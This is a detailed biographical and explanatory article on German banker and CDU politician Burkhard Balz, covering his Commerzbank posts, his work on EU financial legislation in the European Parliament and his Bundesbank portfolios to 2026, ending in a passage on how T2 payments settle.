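# Burkhard Balz's career in banking, the European Parliament and the Bundesbank

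## Balz's banking career and the institutions he joined

Burkhard Balz (born 1969 in Lemgo, North Rhine-Westphalia) is a German banker and politician of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), Germany's main centre-right party. He worked for Commerzbank, a large German commercial bank, sat in the European Parliament from 2009 to 2018, and then joined the Executive Board of the Deutsche Bundesbank, the German central bank. His term there ended on 31 August 2026. The federal finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, gave that date in *Vorschlag des Bundesrates für die Bestellung eines Mitgliedes des Vorstandes* (2026), when he asked the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, to propose a successor. The economist Philipp Nimmermann has held the seat since November 2026.

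### Commerzbank, 1989 to 2009

The Bundesbank's *Burkhard Balz*, a short curriculum vitae from his time on the board, is the main official account of his working life. It begins with his training as a bank clerk at Commerzbank in Hanover from 1989 to 1991. This kind of apprenticeship is a common way into banking in Germany, combining work at the bank with vocational school and requiring no degree. Balz then studied law and political science at the University of Göttingen from 1991 to 2000, and returned to Commerzbank for a traineeship in corporate banking in Hanover and Frankfurt (2000–2001). A German-language summary of his career, which the Austrian business school MCI (2022) printed in an invitation to one of his talks, describes the traineeship more specifically as being in corporate lending.

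His first job after that was in Brussels, as a desk officer in Commerzbank's liaison office to the European Union (2001–2002). Banks use such offices to follow legislation and to give their views to the officials and politicians who write it. The European Commission was then partway through its Financial Services Action Plan, a programme of about forty measures meant to join up national financial markets. Balz therefore saw EU financial law from the industry's side some years before he could vote on it. He returned to Hanover as an adviser to corporate customers (2002–2004), then headed the department there for institutional clients (organisations that invest large sums, such as insurers and pension funds) until 2009.

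In that last post he held "Prokura", a power of representation under German commercial law. The holder can bind the company in almost any transaction that belongs to running a business, but needs special authority to sell its land. The company must enter the power in the public commercial register. Prokura indicates trust and some seniority, but ranks well below a seat on the management board. *Burkhard Balz*, a speaker's biography from the Single Resolution Board (SRB, the EU agency for failing banks), lists him as "Vice-President" for the Hanover branch. The German title in the MCI version is "Abteilungsdirektor", literally department director. "Vice-President" is most likely a translation of that grade, since many banks give the title to middle managers, and it need not mean that he was second in command of the branch.

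Accounts of Balz's career differ slightly on dates. *Burkhard BALZ*, the profile kept by the EPP Group, his former political group in the European Parliament, dates his studies to 1992–1999. It also lists him as holding Prokura from 2004 but directing the institutional business only from 2006, whereas the Bundesbank gives a single entry for 2004 to 2009. The longer entry may combine two steps of one promotion.

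Accounts of Balz's career differ more over Tokyo and London. Some short biographies list both cities among his Commerzbank postings between 2000 and 2009, but the Bundesbank's curriculum vitae lists neither. Both cities come from earlier stays. La Quadrature du Net's *BurkhardBalz* lists one at Commerzbank's securities firm in Tokyo from August to December 1993 and another at the bank's London branch in February and March 1999. The page dates from his first years in Parliament and was part of a database of politicians that the French digital-rights group maintained. Balz was a student during both stays, which were probably placements of the kind banks offer to former apprentices who go on to university.

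The Bundesbank's version is the better source for the posts he held as an employee. It comes from the institution that employed him, and its dates from 2000 onwards match those in the La Quadrature du Net entry. A biography that the European Commission published for a conference in Latvia also names only Brussels and Hanover. This agreement is weak evidence, because Balz presumably supplied the facts for all of these texts. The accounts can still be reconciled, because he very likely did spend time in Tokyo and London, but earlier and more briefly than the short accounts suggest.

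### Party offices and the election of 2009

Balz was active in politics from the start of his banking career. He joined the Junge Union, the Christian Democrats' youth organisation, in 1985, according to the EPP Group, and the CDU itself in 1989, the year he began at Commerzbank. He chaired the Junge Union's Hanover district from 1990 to 1996. The La Quadrature du Net entry lists his local offices. From 1991 he sat on the municipal council of Stadthagen, a town west of Hanover, and on the council of the surrounding Schaumburg district. He was press spokesman of the Schaumburg CDU from 1998 to 2002, its chairman from 2002 to 2006, and a deputy chairman of the party's Hanover district from 2003. In 2008 he also took posts in the CDU's Economic Council, a business association close to the party.

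These offices matter because German candidates for the European Parliament depend on their party for a good place on its list. Voters choose a party's list and cannot change its order. The CDU draws up a separate list in each federal state where it stands, and an assembly of party members or their delegates settles the order by secret ballot months before the election. The election law then divides the party's national total of seats among its state lists according to the votes each list won. A candidate near the top of a large state's list is almost certain to win a seat, while one far down has almost no chance.

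Balz stood in Lower Saxony and won his seat in June 2009 and again in May 2014. His CVs don't mention his place on the list or who backed him for it. His two decades of work in the Hanover party plausibly helped, since the delegates came from the organisations in which he had held office. His banking background may also have helped, because the 2009 election took place during the financial crisis, when a party clearly needed people who understood banks. The dates are consistent with both explanations, so they can't establish which is right.

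A curriculum vitae is good evidence of which posts a person held and when, particularly if an employer publishes it and others could easily spot an error. But it is almost worthless as evidence of influence. The entry "Desk officer, Brussels" doesn't show whether Balz changed anyone's mind there, and the grander titles he held in Parliament don't show his influence either. Judging that requires knowing what each title allowed its holder to do.

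### How the EU makes a financial law

An EU financial law normally starts with the European Commission, the Union's executive, which has a near monopoly on proposing legislation. The Commission sends its proposal to the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers, which must both approve the same wording. In Parliament, the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs (ECON) does most of the detailed work on proposals about banks, insurers or securities markets.

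One committee member, the rapporteur, drafts Parliament's position on a file and leads its negotiations. The rapporteur's draft report consists largely of amendments to the Commission's text. Other members table their own amendments, often several hundred on a big file. The rapporteur then looks for compromises that can win a majority, and the committee votes on the result. It also votes on whether to open talks with the governments, a decision the full Parliament can challenge.

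The talks are called trilogues. Parliament's team meets the Commission and the country holding the Council's six-month presidency, and they negotiate the text until they agree or give up. Any deal is provisional until the full Parliament and the Council vote for it. The Council usually votes by qualified majority, which since November 2014 has required 55% of the member states with 65% of the EU's population. If there is no deal at this stage, the treaties provide for a second reading and then a conciliation committee.

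Parliament is much weaker on some subjects. Under the treaties, the governments must consult Parliament on tax law, on admitting a country to the euro, and on giving the European Central Bank (ECB) tasks in bank supervision, but they make the decision themselves. A rapporteur on such a file has the same title as on any other, but drafts an opinion that the governments may ignore. This applies to Balz, whose reports included one on Latvia's entry into the euro and one on the ECB's supervision of banks, according to the European Commission.

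Even on an ordinary file, a rapporteur decides less than the title suggests. The rapporteur chooses the starting text, the order of the bargaining and which compromises to put forward, which is a real advantage because other members have to react to those choices. But the rapporteur has only one vote in committee, and a majority can rewrite the report.

A shadow rapporteur follows a file for a political group that does not hold the rapporteurship. Shadows do not control the draft, but they can table amendments, attend the rapporteur's compromise meetings and the trilogues, and advise their group how to vote. They can win substantial concessions if the rapporteur needs their group's votes, but may get very little otherwise. The European Commission's biography of Balz separates the reports he presented as rapporteur from a longer list of legislative files he "covered", without specifying whether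 he covered them as rapporteur, as shadow or in some other capacity.

A coordinator leads a political group's work across a committee's files and speaks for the group there. The groups' coordinators meet to divide up the reports, usually by bidding with points that each group receives in proportion to its size. Each coordinator then chooses which members of the group will handle its reports and prepares the group's position before votes. The office gives coordinators no power to amend a text, and they cannot compel colleagues to vote with the group, since members of the European Parliament have a free mandate. Their power lies in choosing people and priorities, so the published files show little of it.

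According to the SRB, Balz was vice-coordinator in ECON for five years and then, from July 2014, coordinator for the European People's Party group (EPP), the centre-right group in which the CDU sits. Some biographies call him the group's "financial policy spokesman" then. This is the same post, as the MCI version gives both titles together, using one to explain the other. The EPP was the largest group in Parliament and so had the most points to use.

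### The banking union

Much of ECON's work in Balz's time concerned the banking union, the EU's system for jointly supervising banks and dealing with failing ones. Common deposit insurance is also planned but not yet agreed. The euro countries began the union in 2012, after several governments had borrowed heavily to rescue their banks, raising doubts about whether they could repay. It was meant to break this link between bank rescues and government debt by moving responsibility for banks from the national to the European level. All euro countries belong to it, and other EU members may join.

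Supervision moved first, in November 2014. The ECB now directly supervises the most important banks in the participating countries, while national authorities supervise the smaller ones under its guidance. The ECB Supervisory Board plans and carries out this work. Its draft decisions take effect unless the ECB's Governing Council, which also sets interest rates, objects.

The Single Resolution Board is responsible for the common handling of failing banks, which the law calls resolution. It has had full powers since January 2016 and decides how to wind up or restructure a large bank without wrecking the rest of the financial system. Under the governing principle, known as bail-in, the bank's shareholders and creditors bear its losses before anyone uses public or industry money. A fund financed by levies on banks can contribute to the remaining losses, but as a rule only after shareholders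 and creditors have absorbed losses equal to at least 8% of the bank's total liabilities.

Common deposit insurance is still missing. Each country has its own scheme, which EU law requires to protect €100,000 per depositor at each bank. In November 2015 the Commission proposed pooling these schemes step by step, but the governments have never agreed to it. German savings banks and cooperative banks, which run their own protection systems, were among the firmest opponents because they did not want their money used to cover deposits in countries with weaker banks.

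The three European Supervisory Authorities are the EU agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets. They have operated across the whole EU since 2011. They mainly draft the detailed technical rules that supervisors apply, and do not supervise banks day to day.

### Who appoints the Bundesbank's Executive Board

In 2018 Balz joined the six-member body that runs the Bundesbank. According to the Bundesbank, the Federal Government nominates the President, the Vice-President and one other member, and the Bundesrat nominates the other three "in agreement with the Federal Government". The Federal President then appoints all six. Press reports tend to describe this as three seats for the Federal Government and three for the states, which is right about who proposes the members but omits the government's role in agreeing to the states' choices.

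The law also requires the Bundesrat to hear the sitting board before it makes a proposal, as Klingbeil reminded the Bundesrat's president in August 2026. Balz's seat was one of the three for which the Bundesrat proposes members. The states leave it to one state to start the search for a candidate, in this case Baden-Württemberg. The Bundesrat's finance committee recommended Nimmermann, a former state secretary from the Greens, and the full chamber voted for him, as the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ex-Staatssekretär von Habeck* reported on 25 September 2026. Balz had left at the end of August and Nimmermann started in November, so the seat was empty for at least two months.

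Party politics plainly plays a part in nominations, but the law limits its influence afterwards. Members normally serve eight years, longer than the term of any German parliament, and may not take instructions from the government or from the state that put them forward.

The ECB's Governing Council sets interest rates for the whole Eurosystem, which consists of the ECB and the national central banks of the euro countries. The Bundesbank's President is the only member of its Executive Board who sits on the council, so the others have no vote on rates. They are each responsible for a portfolio, which is a set of Bundesbank departments. The board assigns the portfolios and can change them at any time. It reshuffled them when two members left at the end of 2023, for instance, and in autumn 2026 it put off assigning Nimmermann a portfolio until he had taken up his post. His official Bundesbank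 curriculum vitae, *Dr Philipp Nimmermann*, first appeared with the space under "Responsibilities" blank.

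## His work in the European Parliament, 2009 to 2018

Balz took his seat in July 2009 and was a full member of ECON until he left Parliament at the end of August 2018. In his first two years he also sat on a special committee on the financial, economic and social crisis. In 2015 he joined a special committee on governments' tax deals with multinational companies, and in 2016 a committee of inquiry into money laundering and tax evasion. These three committees could hold hearings and make recommendations, but they could not amend laws.

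His role in the EPP group mattered more for legislation. According to the SRB's biography, he became the group's coordinator in ECON in July 2014, after five years as vice-coordinator, and spoke for it on financial services, economic governance, monetary policy, competition and tax. These areas cover nearly all of the committee's work. He also joined the EPP Group's Bureau, part of its leadership.

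Parliament publishes drafts, amendments, votes and debates, but not records of the political groups' internal meetings. A reader can therefore learn that Balz tabled a text and that a majority adopted it, but usually not whose idea it was or what he conceded in exchange.

### Solvency II

Balz's largest file was the Omnibus II directive. It amended Solvency II, a 2009 directive that ties the capital an insurer must hold to the risks it runs. Before Solvency II could apply, the EU had to adapt it to the Lisbon Treaty, which had changed how the European Commission makes detailed rules, and to the new European insurance authority, EIOPA. The Commission proposed the changes in January 2011. The Commission's *ORDINARY LEGISLATIVE procedure*, a short record of the file, lists Balz as rapporteur.

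His draft report of July 2011 would have given EIOPA more power to draft technical standards, according to MLex's *EP Document* (2011). The argument over life insurance was harder, because insurers had promised customers fixed returns decades ahead and interest rates were falling.

An insurer values such a promise by working out how much money it needs today to meet it, given the interest it can earn in the meantime. Lower rates mean a larger sum. Markets provide reliable rates only for a limited number of years ahead, so beyond some point the insurer has to extrapolate towards an assumed long-run rate. Suppose it owes €100 in 40 years, the market rate is 2% and the assumed rate is 4.2%, the figure EIOPA used when the rules began. If the assumed rate takes over after 30 years, the insurer must set aside about €37 today. If it takes over after 20 years, about €30 is enough. (The actual method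 moves towards the assumed rate gradually, which makes the gap smaller.)

In amendments collected in Parltrack's *Activities of Burkhard BALZ related to 2011/0006(COD)*, Balz proposed starting the extrapolation early, as soon as markets were no longer deep and liquid enough for insurers to rely on. He argued that this would prevent "artificial volatility", meaning swings in an insurer's reported capital that reflect market noise more than its ability to pay. ECON's March 2012 report set the starting point for the euro at 20 years, according to the European Parliament's summary, *European Supervisory Authorities* (2012). The committee also wanted supervisors to be able to demand a full list of an insurer's assets, and EIOPA to mediate when national supervisors disagreed. It opposed applying the solvency requirements to occupational pension funds.

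Sven Giegold, who followed the legislation for the Greens/EFA group, said in a statement published by the group that the committee's vote was a good day for the insurance lobby. The talks with the governments then dragged on, partly because Parliament asked for a study of how the long-term measures would work in practice. The negotiators reached a deal on 13 November 2013.

Parliament debated and adopted it on 11 March 2014. In the debate, transcribed in the European Parliament's *Europäische Aufsichtsbehörde für das Versicherungswesen und die betriebliche Altersversorgung und Europäische Wertpapieraufsichtsbehörde* (2014), Balz argued that short-term price swings should not affect insurers' accounts in full, because insurers usually hold their investments for a very long time or until they mature. His other main points were that small and medium-sized insurers needed rules in proportion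 to their size, and that if the ECB could keep interest rates low to help troubled banks, policyholders should not have to pay for it. The deal therefore included measures to dampen market swings and a transitional period for existing contracts.

Giegold replied that the industry, backed by national governments, had pushed down capital requirements and reserves by about €200 billion, and that the new rules were less safe and less friendly to consumers. He did not explain how he arrived at that figure. The underlying disagreement was about when a fall in prices is a real loss. Balz's measures were reasonable for insurers that could hold a bond until it matured, because they would lose nothing from a temporary dip in its price. The measures were risky if the borrower defaulted or interest rates stayed low for decades, because an insurer that had set aside less would have less to pay its customers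 with.

Giegold also said that Parliament's original position had been friendlier to consumers, and that the governments had weakened it further. If so, the final text does not reliably show what Balz wanted. The Council adopted the directive on 14 April 2014, and Solvency II has applied since 1 January 2016. Balz later opposed an early revision, as the trade publication Risk.net reported in *'No appetite to reopen Solvency II' in face of global capital standards*. The long-term measures eventually came up for review. The European Parliament's *Amendments to the Solvency II Directive* (2023) names the rapporteur as Markus Ferber, another German Christian Democrat, from the CDU's Bavarian sister party, the CSU.

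### Latvia's adoption of the euro

In 2013 Balz was rapporteur on Latvia's application to join the euro. Latvia had kept its currency's fixed rate against the euro through a deep recession, and now had to show that its inflation, public finances, exchange rate and long-term interest rates met the treaty's tests. The Commission concluded in June that Latvia was ready. The ECB was more guarded, partly because many Latvian banks depended on deposits from abroad.

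Balz recommended that Latvia join the euro. Parliament agreed in July, and the governments approved Latvia's entry a few days later. It adopted the euro on 1 January 2014. The governments only had to consult Parliament, so the vote gave political support but could not have blocked Latvia's entry. The ECB's worry proved justified in 2018, when ABLV, a large Latvian bank with many foreign customers, collapsed after the US Treasury accused it of money laundering.

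### The European Supervisory Authorities

The EU created the three authorities in response to the financial crisis. In February 2009, a group of experts under Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund, proposed stronger European supervision. The founding laws followed in November 2010, according to the European Commission.

Peter Skinner, a British Labour member, was rapporteur for the law that created EIOPA. Balz's own formal role came in 2017, when he and Pervenche Berès, a French Socialist, were co-rapporteurs for the Commission's proposed broad reform of the authorities. The Commission wanted full-time executive boards to run them, fees from the financial industry to replace national supervisors' contributions, and more direct supervision of markets by the securities authority. National supervisors stood to lose influence, and several governments objected.

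Balz shared responsibility for the early work on this file but left before the committee voted. Othmar Karas, an Austrian member of the EPP, took over his half and negotiated the final deal with Berès in March 2019. Parliament approved it that April. The law left out the industry fees and the new executive boards, but gave the securities authority some additional direct powers and the banking authority a larger role in fighting money laundering.

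### The banking union and who drafted it

Balz was vice-coordinator while Parliament worked on the main banking union laws, but he was not rapporteur for any of the three central ones. Marianne Thyssen, a Belgian EPP member, drafted Parliament's position on the regulation that made the ECB a bank supervisor. Gunnar Hökmark, a Swedish EPP member, was rapporteur for the Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive, which sets out how authorities deal with failing banks. Elisa Ferreira, a Portuguese Socialist, was rapporteur for the single resolution mechanism, the system around the SRB.

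The European Commission's biography of Balz credits him with a report on the ECB's supervision of banks. Thyssen drafted the report on the regulation that established this supervision, so the biography presumably refers to a different text or to supporting work. Parliament could not veto that regulation, but it could veto a companion law on the banking authority. It delayed the final votes on both until the ECB had agreed to answer to Parliament for its supervision. The package passed in September 2013. According to the European Commission's *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026), the ECB directly supervises 111 banks, which hold more than 85% of the banking union's banking assets.

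Parliament adopted the other two laws in April 2014. Both contain the bail-in rule that Balz later used in his argument about deposit insurance.

If a failing bank with €100 billion of liabilities and own funds, including €6 billion of shareholders' money, loses €10 billion, its owners and creditors must bear at least €8 billion (8% of the €100 billion) before a resolution fund may contribute. The shareholders lose their €6 billion, and the authority cancels at least €2 billion of what the bank owes its creditors, starting with those who rank lowest. The fund may then cover the remaining €2 billion, or the authority can make creditors bear that too.

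The bank has now covered its loss but has no capital, so it can't reopen. Suppose it needs another €5 billion. The fund's contribution is normally limited to 5% of the same total, or €5 billion, of which it has already used €2 billion. It can add at most €3 billion, so creditors provide the other €2 billion by having their claims turned into shares. In the end owners and creditors contribute €10 billion and the fund €5 billion.

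These rules have several exceptions. Authorities may not bail in deposits covered by the €100,000 guarantee, secured debts or employees' wages. In extraordinary circumstances the fund can contribute more than 5%, once the authority has written off all unsecured claims that rank below deposits. The directive also lets countries set the threshold for some banks at 20% of risk-weighted assets (assets counted according to how risky they are) instead of 8% of liabilities. The procedure does not apply if the SRB finds no public interest in resolving a bank. It found none for two banks in the Veneto region in 2017, and Italy wound them up under national law and spent nearly €5 billion of public money on the sale of their healthy parts.

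The banking union's fund now holds more than €81 billion, all of it from banks. Parliament still supports the principle that banks should provide this money. Its April resolution, *Banking Union* (2026), would allow public money only as a last resort.

### The dispute over common deposit insurance

The common deposit insurance that the European Commission proposed in November 2015 would have expanded in three stages (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2015). A European fund would have backed up the national schemes for three years (reinsurance), shared costs with them for the next four (co-insurance), and then insured deposits in full.

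Esther de Lange, a Dutch member of the EPP, was rapporteur for the deposit insurance proposal (Stuchlik, 2016, *European Deposit Insurance Scheme*). Balz, her group's coordinator, nevertheless tabled 32 amendments to it, which are the best record of his position (Parltrack, *32 Amendments of Burkhard BALZ related to 2015/0270(COD)*).

The Commission had written that steps towards common insurance should already be taken as a priority. Balz changed this to say they "could only be taken after effective risk reduction has been advanced". Elsewhere he replaced "should" with "could", and he deleted the aim of a fully shared scheme. One of his two main reasons was moral hazard, the danger that banks and governments will take more risks if others share the cost. The other was that banks hold a great deal of their own government's debt, so a government in trouble can bring down its banks too.

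His amendments turned this into a timetable with conditions. Reinsurance could start in 2021 at the earliest. By then banks would have to build up bail-in buffers of at least 8% of their liabilities and pass an asset quality review. The EU would also need a binding limit on bank borrowing and minimum common rules on insolvency. National schemes would have to repay any support within three years.

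The second and last stage of Balz's scheme could begin in 2026 at the earliest. It also required stricter rules on the government debt that banks hold and a procedure for restructuring the debts of governments that cannot pay. Even then, the European fund would cover no more than 20% of the losses that a national scheme could not meet itself. The Commission had proposed the same 20% for the first stage of its own scheme.

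Balz also proposed special rules for institutional protection schemes, such as those of the German savings banks and cooperative banks. They would have had to hold more money than ordinary schemes, but only a third of it would have counted towards the European fund. He had been on an advisory board of the Sparda banks, a group of cooperative banks, since 2012. This connection is relevant but does not necessarily explain his amendments, because the German government, with Wolfgang Schäuble of the CDU as finance minister, also wanted risks reduced first.

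It is unclear how far Balz spoke for his group. In the European Parliament's list of amendments, he tabled a change to the proposal's title under his name alone, while the Green leader Philippe Lamberts tabled one on behalf of his group. The published texts don't show whether De Lange agreed with much of what Balz wanted or the two were bargaining with each other.

Supporters of the scheme answered that waiting preserves the danger Balz wanted to remove. Savers who think a national scheme is only as strong as the government behind it have a reason to withdraw their money when that government gets into trouble, which can bring down even sound banks. A European pool is less likely to run out after one large failure, and riskier banks can pay higher contributions, which limits moral hazard. Peter Simon, a German Social Democrat, kept the goal of a single scheme in the passage that Balz rewrote.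 According to Parltrack's *46 Amendments of Peter SIMON related to 2015/0270(COD)*, he wanted to add a public safety net at the European Stability Mechanism, the euro countries' rescue fund.

The supporters' case has become stronger since then. In its 2026 resolution, Parliament noted that banks under ECB supervision had capital of about 16% of their risk-weighted assets in mid-2025 and that bad loans had fallen to 2.2% of all loans, but complained that risk sharing had not kept pace. Several of Balz's conditions for the first stage are now law, including the borrowing limit and the rules on bail-in buffers, and Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on parts of insolvency law in November 2025. His objection to the second stage has held up better. EU rules still generally treat euro governments' debt as risk-free when setting banks' capital requirements, and Parliament conceded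 in the same resolution that this might be a problem. Balz had been consistent on this point, since ECON had already criticised the zero-risk treatment of government bonds in its 2012 report on his insurance file.

Parliament did not settle its position before he left. ECON adopted a report in April 2024, with Karas as rapporteur. It limited the first stage to loans between schemes, with no sharing of losses, according to the European Parliament's *European deposit insurance scheme (EDIS)*. A full insurance scheme would depend on a later review, which would also look at banks' holdings of government debt. The report was closer to Balz's cautious position than to the Commission's original plan, although his amendments would eventually have allowed some sharing of losses.

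The European Commission plans to replace the 2015 proposal with a new one in the first quarter of 2027, as John Berrigan, its top official for financial services, announced in *Strengthening the EU banking sector* (2026). In November 2026, the European Banking Authority repeated its support for a common scheme, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *EBA backs European deposit insurance push as banking union advances* (2026). The new proposal is meant to deal with national schemes that run short of cash and to stop the failure of a cross-border bank from hitting one country too hard, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Commission Communication on the Competitiveness of the Banking Sector*. The first aim would fit a system of loans like the one in Karas's report. The second might require countries to share losses, which Balz wanted to cap at 20%.

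## His appointment to the Bundesbank and his responsibilities there, 2018 to 2026

Balz moved directly from Parliament to the Bundesbank. The Federal President appointed him and Sabine Mauderer, a manager at the state-owned development bank KfW, to the Executive Board effective 1 September 2018, according to an official Bundesbank notice (2018). That was a Saturday, so they started work on Monday, 3 September. The board had had four members instead of six since Andreas Dombret and Carl-Ludwig Thiele left on 30 April.

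### Whose seat he took

The official notice lists the two departures and the two arrivals without pairing them, but by nominating body Balz followed Thiele and Mauderer followed Dombret. Balz held one of the seats for which the Bundesrat proposes the member. The Bundesrat had also proposed Thiele, in 2010, whereas the Federal Government had nominated Dombret. Thiele is therefore a better answer than Dombret, whom Wikipedia gives as Balz's predecessor.

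Thiele's and Dombret's duties don't show which of them Balz succeeded, because he took over work from both. Late in 2016, Thiele was responsible for payments, while Dombret had banking supervision and a department for economic education, the Bundesbank's university and cooperation with other central banks, according to the Bundesbank's *Dr Joachim Wuermeling takes up office; Executive Board agrees allocation of responsibilities*. Balz received payments and the education department. Less than two years earlier, Thiele had been responsible for education as well as payments and cash, according to the Bundesbank's *Dr Johannes Beermann takes up office; Executive Board agrees allocation of responsibilities*. The board reallocates departments whenever members join or leave, so a member's department is poor evidence of which seat that member holds.

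### The board's hearing and the question of independence

The board is consulted before a nomination but cannot veto it, so the Bundesrat could have proposed Balz even if his future colleagues had objected. The later nomination of the economist Fritzi Köhler-Geib illustrates the procedure. The Bundesrat's finance committee recommended her in 2024. The board discussed her nomination on 17 September, raised no objections and told the Bundesrat so, according to the Bundesbank's *Executive Board consultation regarding the recommendation by the Bundesrat's Financial Committee* (2024). She took office on 1 November. Raising no objections is weaker than endorsing a candidate, and members who will soon have to work with the candidate have little reason to be more critical in public.

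Balz came directly from a leading party post to an institution that the law protects from political instructions. The usual worry about such a move is that a former politician will keep considering what suits the party, even without instructions. An eight-year term only partly addresses this worry, because the law allows reappointment and a member who wants a second term still has a reason to stay on good terms with the governments that decide on it.

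A better reply in Balz's case is that his departments gave him little opportunity to favour anyone. He had no vote on interest rates, and payment systems process transfers in the same way whichever party is in office. This reply became weaker as the digital euro took up more of his work, because the project needed a law. The European Commission proposed one in June 2023, and ECON, his former committee, had to take a position on it. His contacts there were useful to the Bundesbank, but they also made it harder to tell whether he was giving technical advice as a central banker or campaigning as a politician.

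The Bundesbank Act requires board members to have special professional qualifications. Balz could point to his years at Commerzbank and nine more working on financial legislation, although his jobs at the bank had been with corporate and institutional clients, not in payment operations. This gap is probably not serious, because a specialist heads each of the large departments and the board member's job is to direct these specialists and answer for their work.

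His background was also normal for the seats that the states fill. Thiele had sat in the Bundestag, the German parliament, for the liberal Free Democrats (FDP). Johannes Beermann, a Christian Democrat, had run the state chancellery of Saxony. Joachim Wuermeling had been a member of the European Parliament for the CSU and then a state secretary in Berlin. From September 2018 Beermann, Wuermeling and Balz held all three of the Bundesrat's seats, so Balz's appointment was unremarkable for the time, though that doesn't answer the objection to the practice.

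### How his portfolio changed

The board decides by simple majority, but under the Bundesbank Act it can't divide the departments against the President's will. Balz served under two Presidents, Jens Weidmann until the end of 2021 and then Joachim Nagel, whom the Federal President appointed with effect from 7 January 2022, according to a notice from the Bundesbank (2022). Balz's duties stayed the same under Nagel.

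| In force from | Balz's responsibilities | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2018 | Payments and settlement systems; economic education, university and international central bank dialogue | Balz and Mauderer joined |
| January 2022 | Unchanged | Nagel succeeded Weidmann |
| By 1 April 2023 | Cash management added | Beermann had left on 31 December 2022 |
| January 2024 | Temporary allocation among three members | Claudia Buch and Wuermeling had left |
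| 2 September 2024 | Cash management; payments and settlement systems; digital euro; Centre for International Central Bank Dialogue; information technology (temporary) | Lutz Lienenkämper and Michael Theurer joined |
| November 2024 | The same without information technology, until 31 August 2026 | Köhler-Geib joined |

The first entry comes from the Bundesbank's *Executive Board agrees allocation of responsibilities* and appears again in a document of the same title published under Nagel.

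Balz most likely took over responsibility for cash at the start of 2023. Beermann left at the end of 2022, according to an official notice from the Bundesbank (2023). When the Bundesbank (2023) announced the allocation of responsibilities for 1 April 2023, it listed cash under Balz but described his responsibilities as unchanged, so he must have had cash already. He now held the same three areas as Thiele had in early 2015.

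The reshuffle of September 2024 changed Balz's portfolio more. According to the Bundesbank's *Executive Board agrees allocation of responsibilities* (2024), he received a separate department for the digital euro and kept the centre for dialogue with other central banks. Economic education and the university went to human resources, under Lienenkämper, and the Bundesbank's *Organisation Chart Central Office* (2024) lists them there in November. Lienenkämper was still chairing the university's practice council in January 2026, according to the Hochschule der Deutschen Bundesbank (2026). Balz's new portfolio was more uniform than his earlier ones, since nearly all of it concerned the forms of money that people and banks use to pay.

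Balz was responsible for information technology only temporarily. In September 2024 the sixth seat on the board was still empty, and the other members divided up the departments reserved for it. Nagel took risk control and research, Mauderer took data and statistics, and Balz took IT. Köhler-Geib joined two months later and took over all of these areas that year, according to the House of Finance's *Research Provides an Evidence-Based Foundation for Policy Decisions* (2025). She was still responsible for IT in June 2026, when she spoke at a conference (Tech Europe's *Fritzi Köhler-Geib* (2026)). Balz may have been responsible for IT for longer than two months, because Wuermeling had the department only until the end of 2023 and someone had to take it over then.

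According to the published allocations, Balz was never responsible for the markets department, which carries out monetary policy operations and manages the Bundesbank's own investments. Wuermeling was responsible for it before September 2018, and Mauderer afterwards.

### Three members for eight months

The Bundesbank's board shrank from six members to three in 2023. Beermann's seat was empty from January. Wuermeling, who had told his colleagues that he wanted a new position in 2024, left on 31 December, some months before his term ended. Buch, the Vice-President, left the same day to chair the ECB Supervisory Board. Nagel, Mauderer and Balz then ran the Bundesbank alone until 2 September 2024, when Mauderer became Vice-President and Lienenkämper and Theurer joined the board. The board did not have six members again until 1 November, according to a Bundesbank notice (2024).

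The three remaining members divided up the departments of those who had left. The Bundesbank also created the post of chief operating officer, who took over construction, procurement and administration on 15 January 2024 and reported to the whole board, so none of the three had to manage these areas alone. Each member also had more influence on decisions, because a majority when everyone votes is two votes on a board of three, compared with four on a board of six. Balz had a third of the votes on all the board's business, most of which did not concern payments.

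In these months Balz also represented the Bundesbank on the ECB Supervisory Board, which Buch now chaired. The Bundesbank links this seat to its banking supervision department, and Buch took over both from Wuermeling in April 2023. Balz therefore probably ran the department for a time in 2024, until Theurer, a former FDP politician, took it over.

The seat carried less power than its name suggests, because BaFin, Germany's separate financial supervisor, is also represented on the Supervisory Board and shares a single vote with the Bundesbank. Balz was still present when the board prepared decisions on the largest banks in the euro area. The laws that established this system of supervision had passed through ECON while he was on the committee.

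Balz had no comparable role in monetary policy. Nagel sat on the ECB's Governing Council, and Mauderer accompanied him there, according to the Bundesbank.

### What the departments did

Payments was the only one of Balz's responsibilities that he held throughout his time at the Bundesbank. The bank's *Organisation Chart Central Office* (2026) lists six payments departments as of August 2026. They managed accounts, provided payment services, handled financial assets, served the German users of the Eurosystem's settlement systems, helped to run those systems for the whole euro area, and dealt with policy and oversight. Oversight means checking that payment systems, including private ones, are safe and efficient. The Bundesbank was therefore both an operator in this market and one of its overseers, which is common among central banks but can be awkward if a private system competes with a public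 one.

On the operating side, for example, if a machine maker in Hanover owes a supplier in Madrid €2 million and wants the money to arrive the same day, the payment goes through T2, the Eurosystem's system for large and urgent transfers.

1. The machine maker sends the order to its bank, Bank A. The bank checks it, screens it against sanctions lists and takes €2 million off the customer's account.
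2. Bank A sends T2 a message with the amount, the supplier's details and the name of the supplier's bank, Bank B.
3. T2 checks that the message is complete, that it isn't a duplicate and that Bank A has enough money. This money is a balance that Bank A keeps at the Bundesbank. Say it is €5 million.
4. T2 takes €2 million from Bank A's balance and adds it to Bank B's balance at the Spanish central bank in one step. Bank A now has €3 million. If Bank B had €1 million before, it now has €3 million too.
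5. T2 forwards the message to Bank B, which credits the supplier.

The payment is final at the fourth step. If Bank A fails an hour later, its administrator can't demand the money back, so Bank B can safely pay the supplier at once. The banks could manage with less cash if they added up their payments all day and settled only the difference in the evening. But Bank B would then be lending to Bank A until the evening, often without having chosen to, and one failure could leave many banks short of money.

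Immediate settlement requires banks to have enough money at the right moment. If Bank A has only €1.5 million, its €2 million payment to Bank B waits in a queue. If Bank B also has a payment of €0.8 million to Bank A waiting, T2 can settle the two together, because Bank A then needs only €1.2 million and ends up with €0.3 million. Bank A can also borrow from the Bundesbank interest-free until the evening if it has pledged good collateral.

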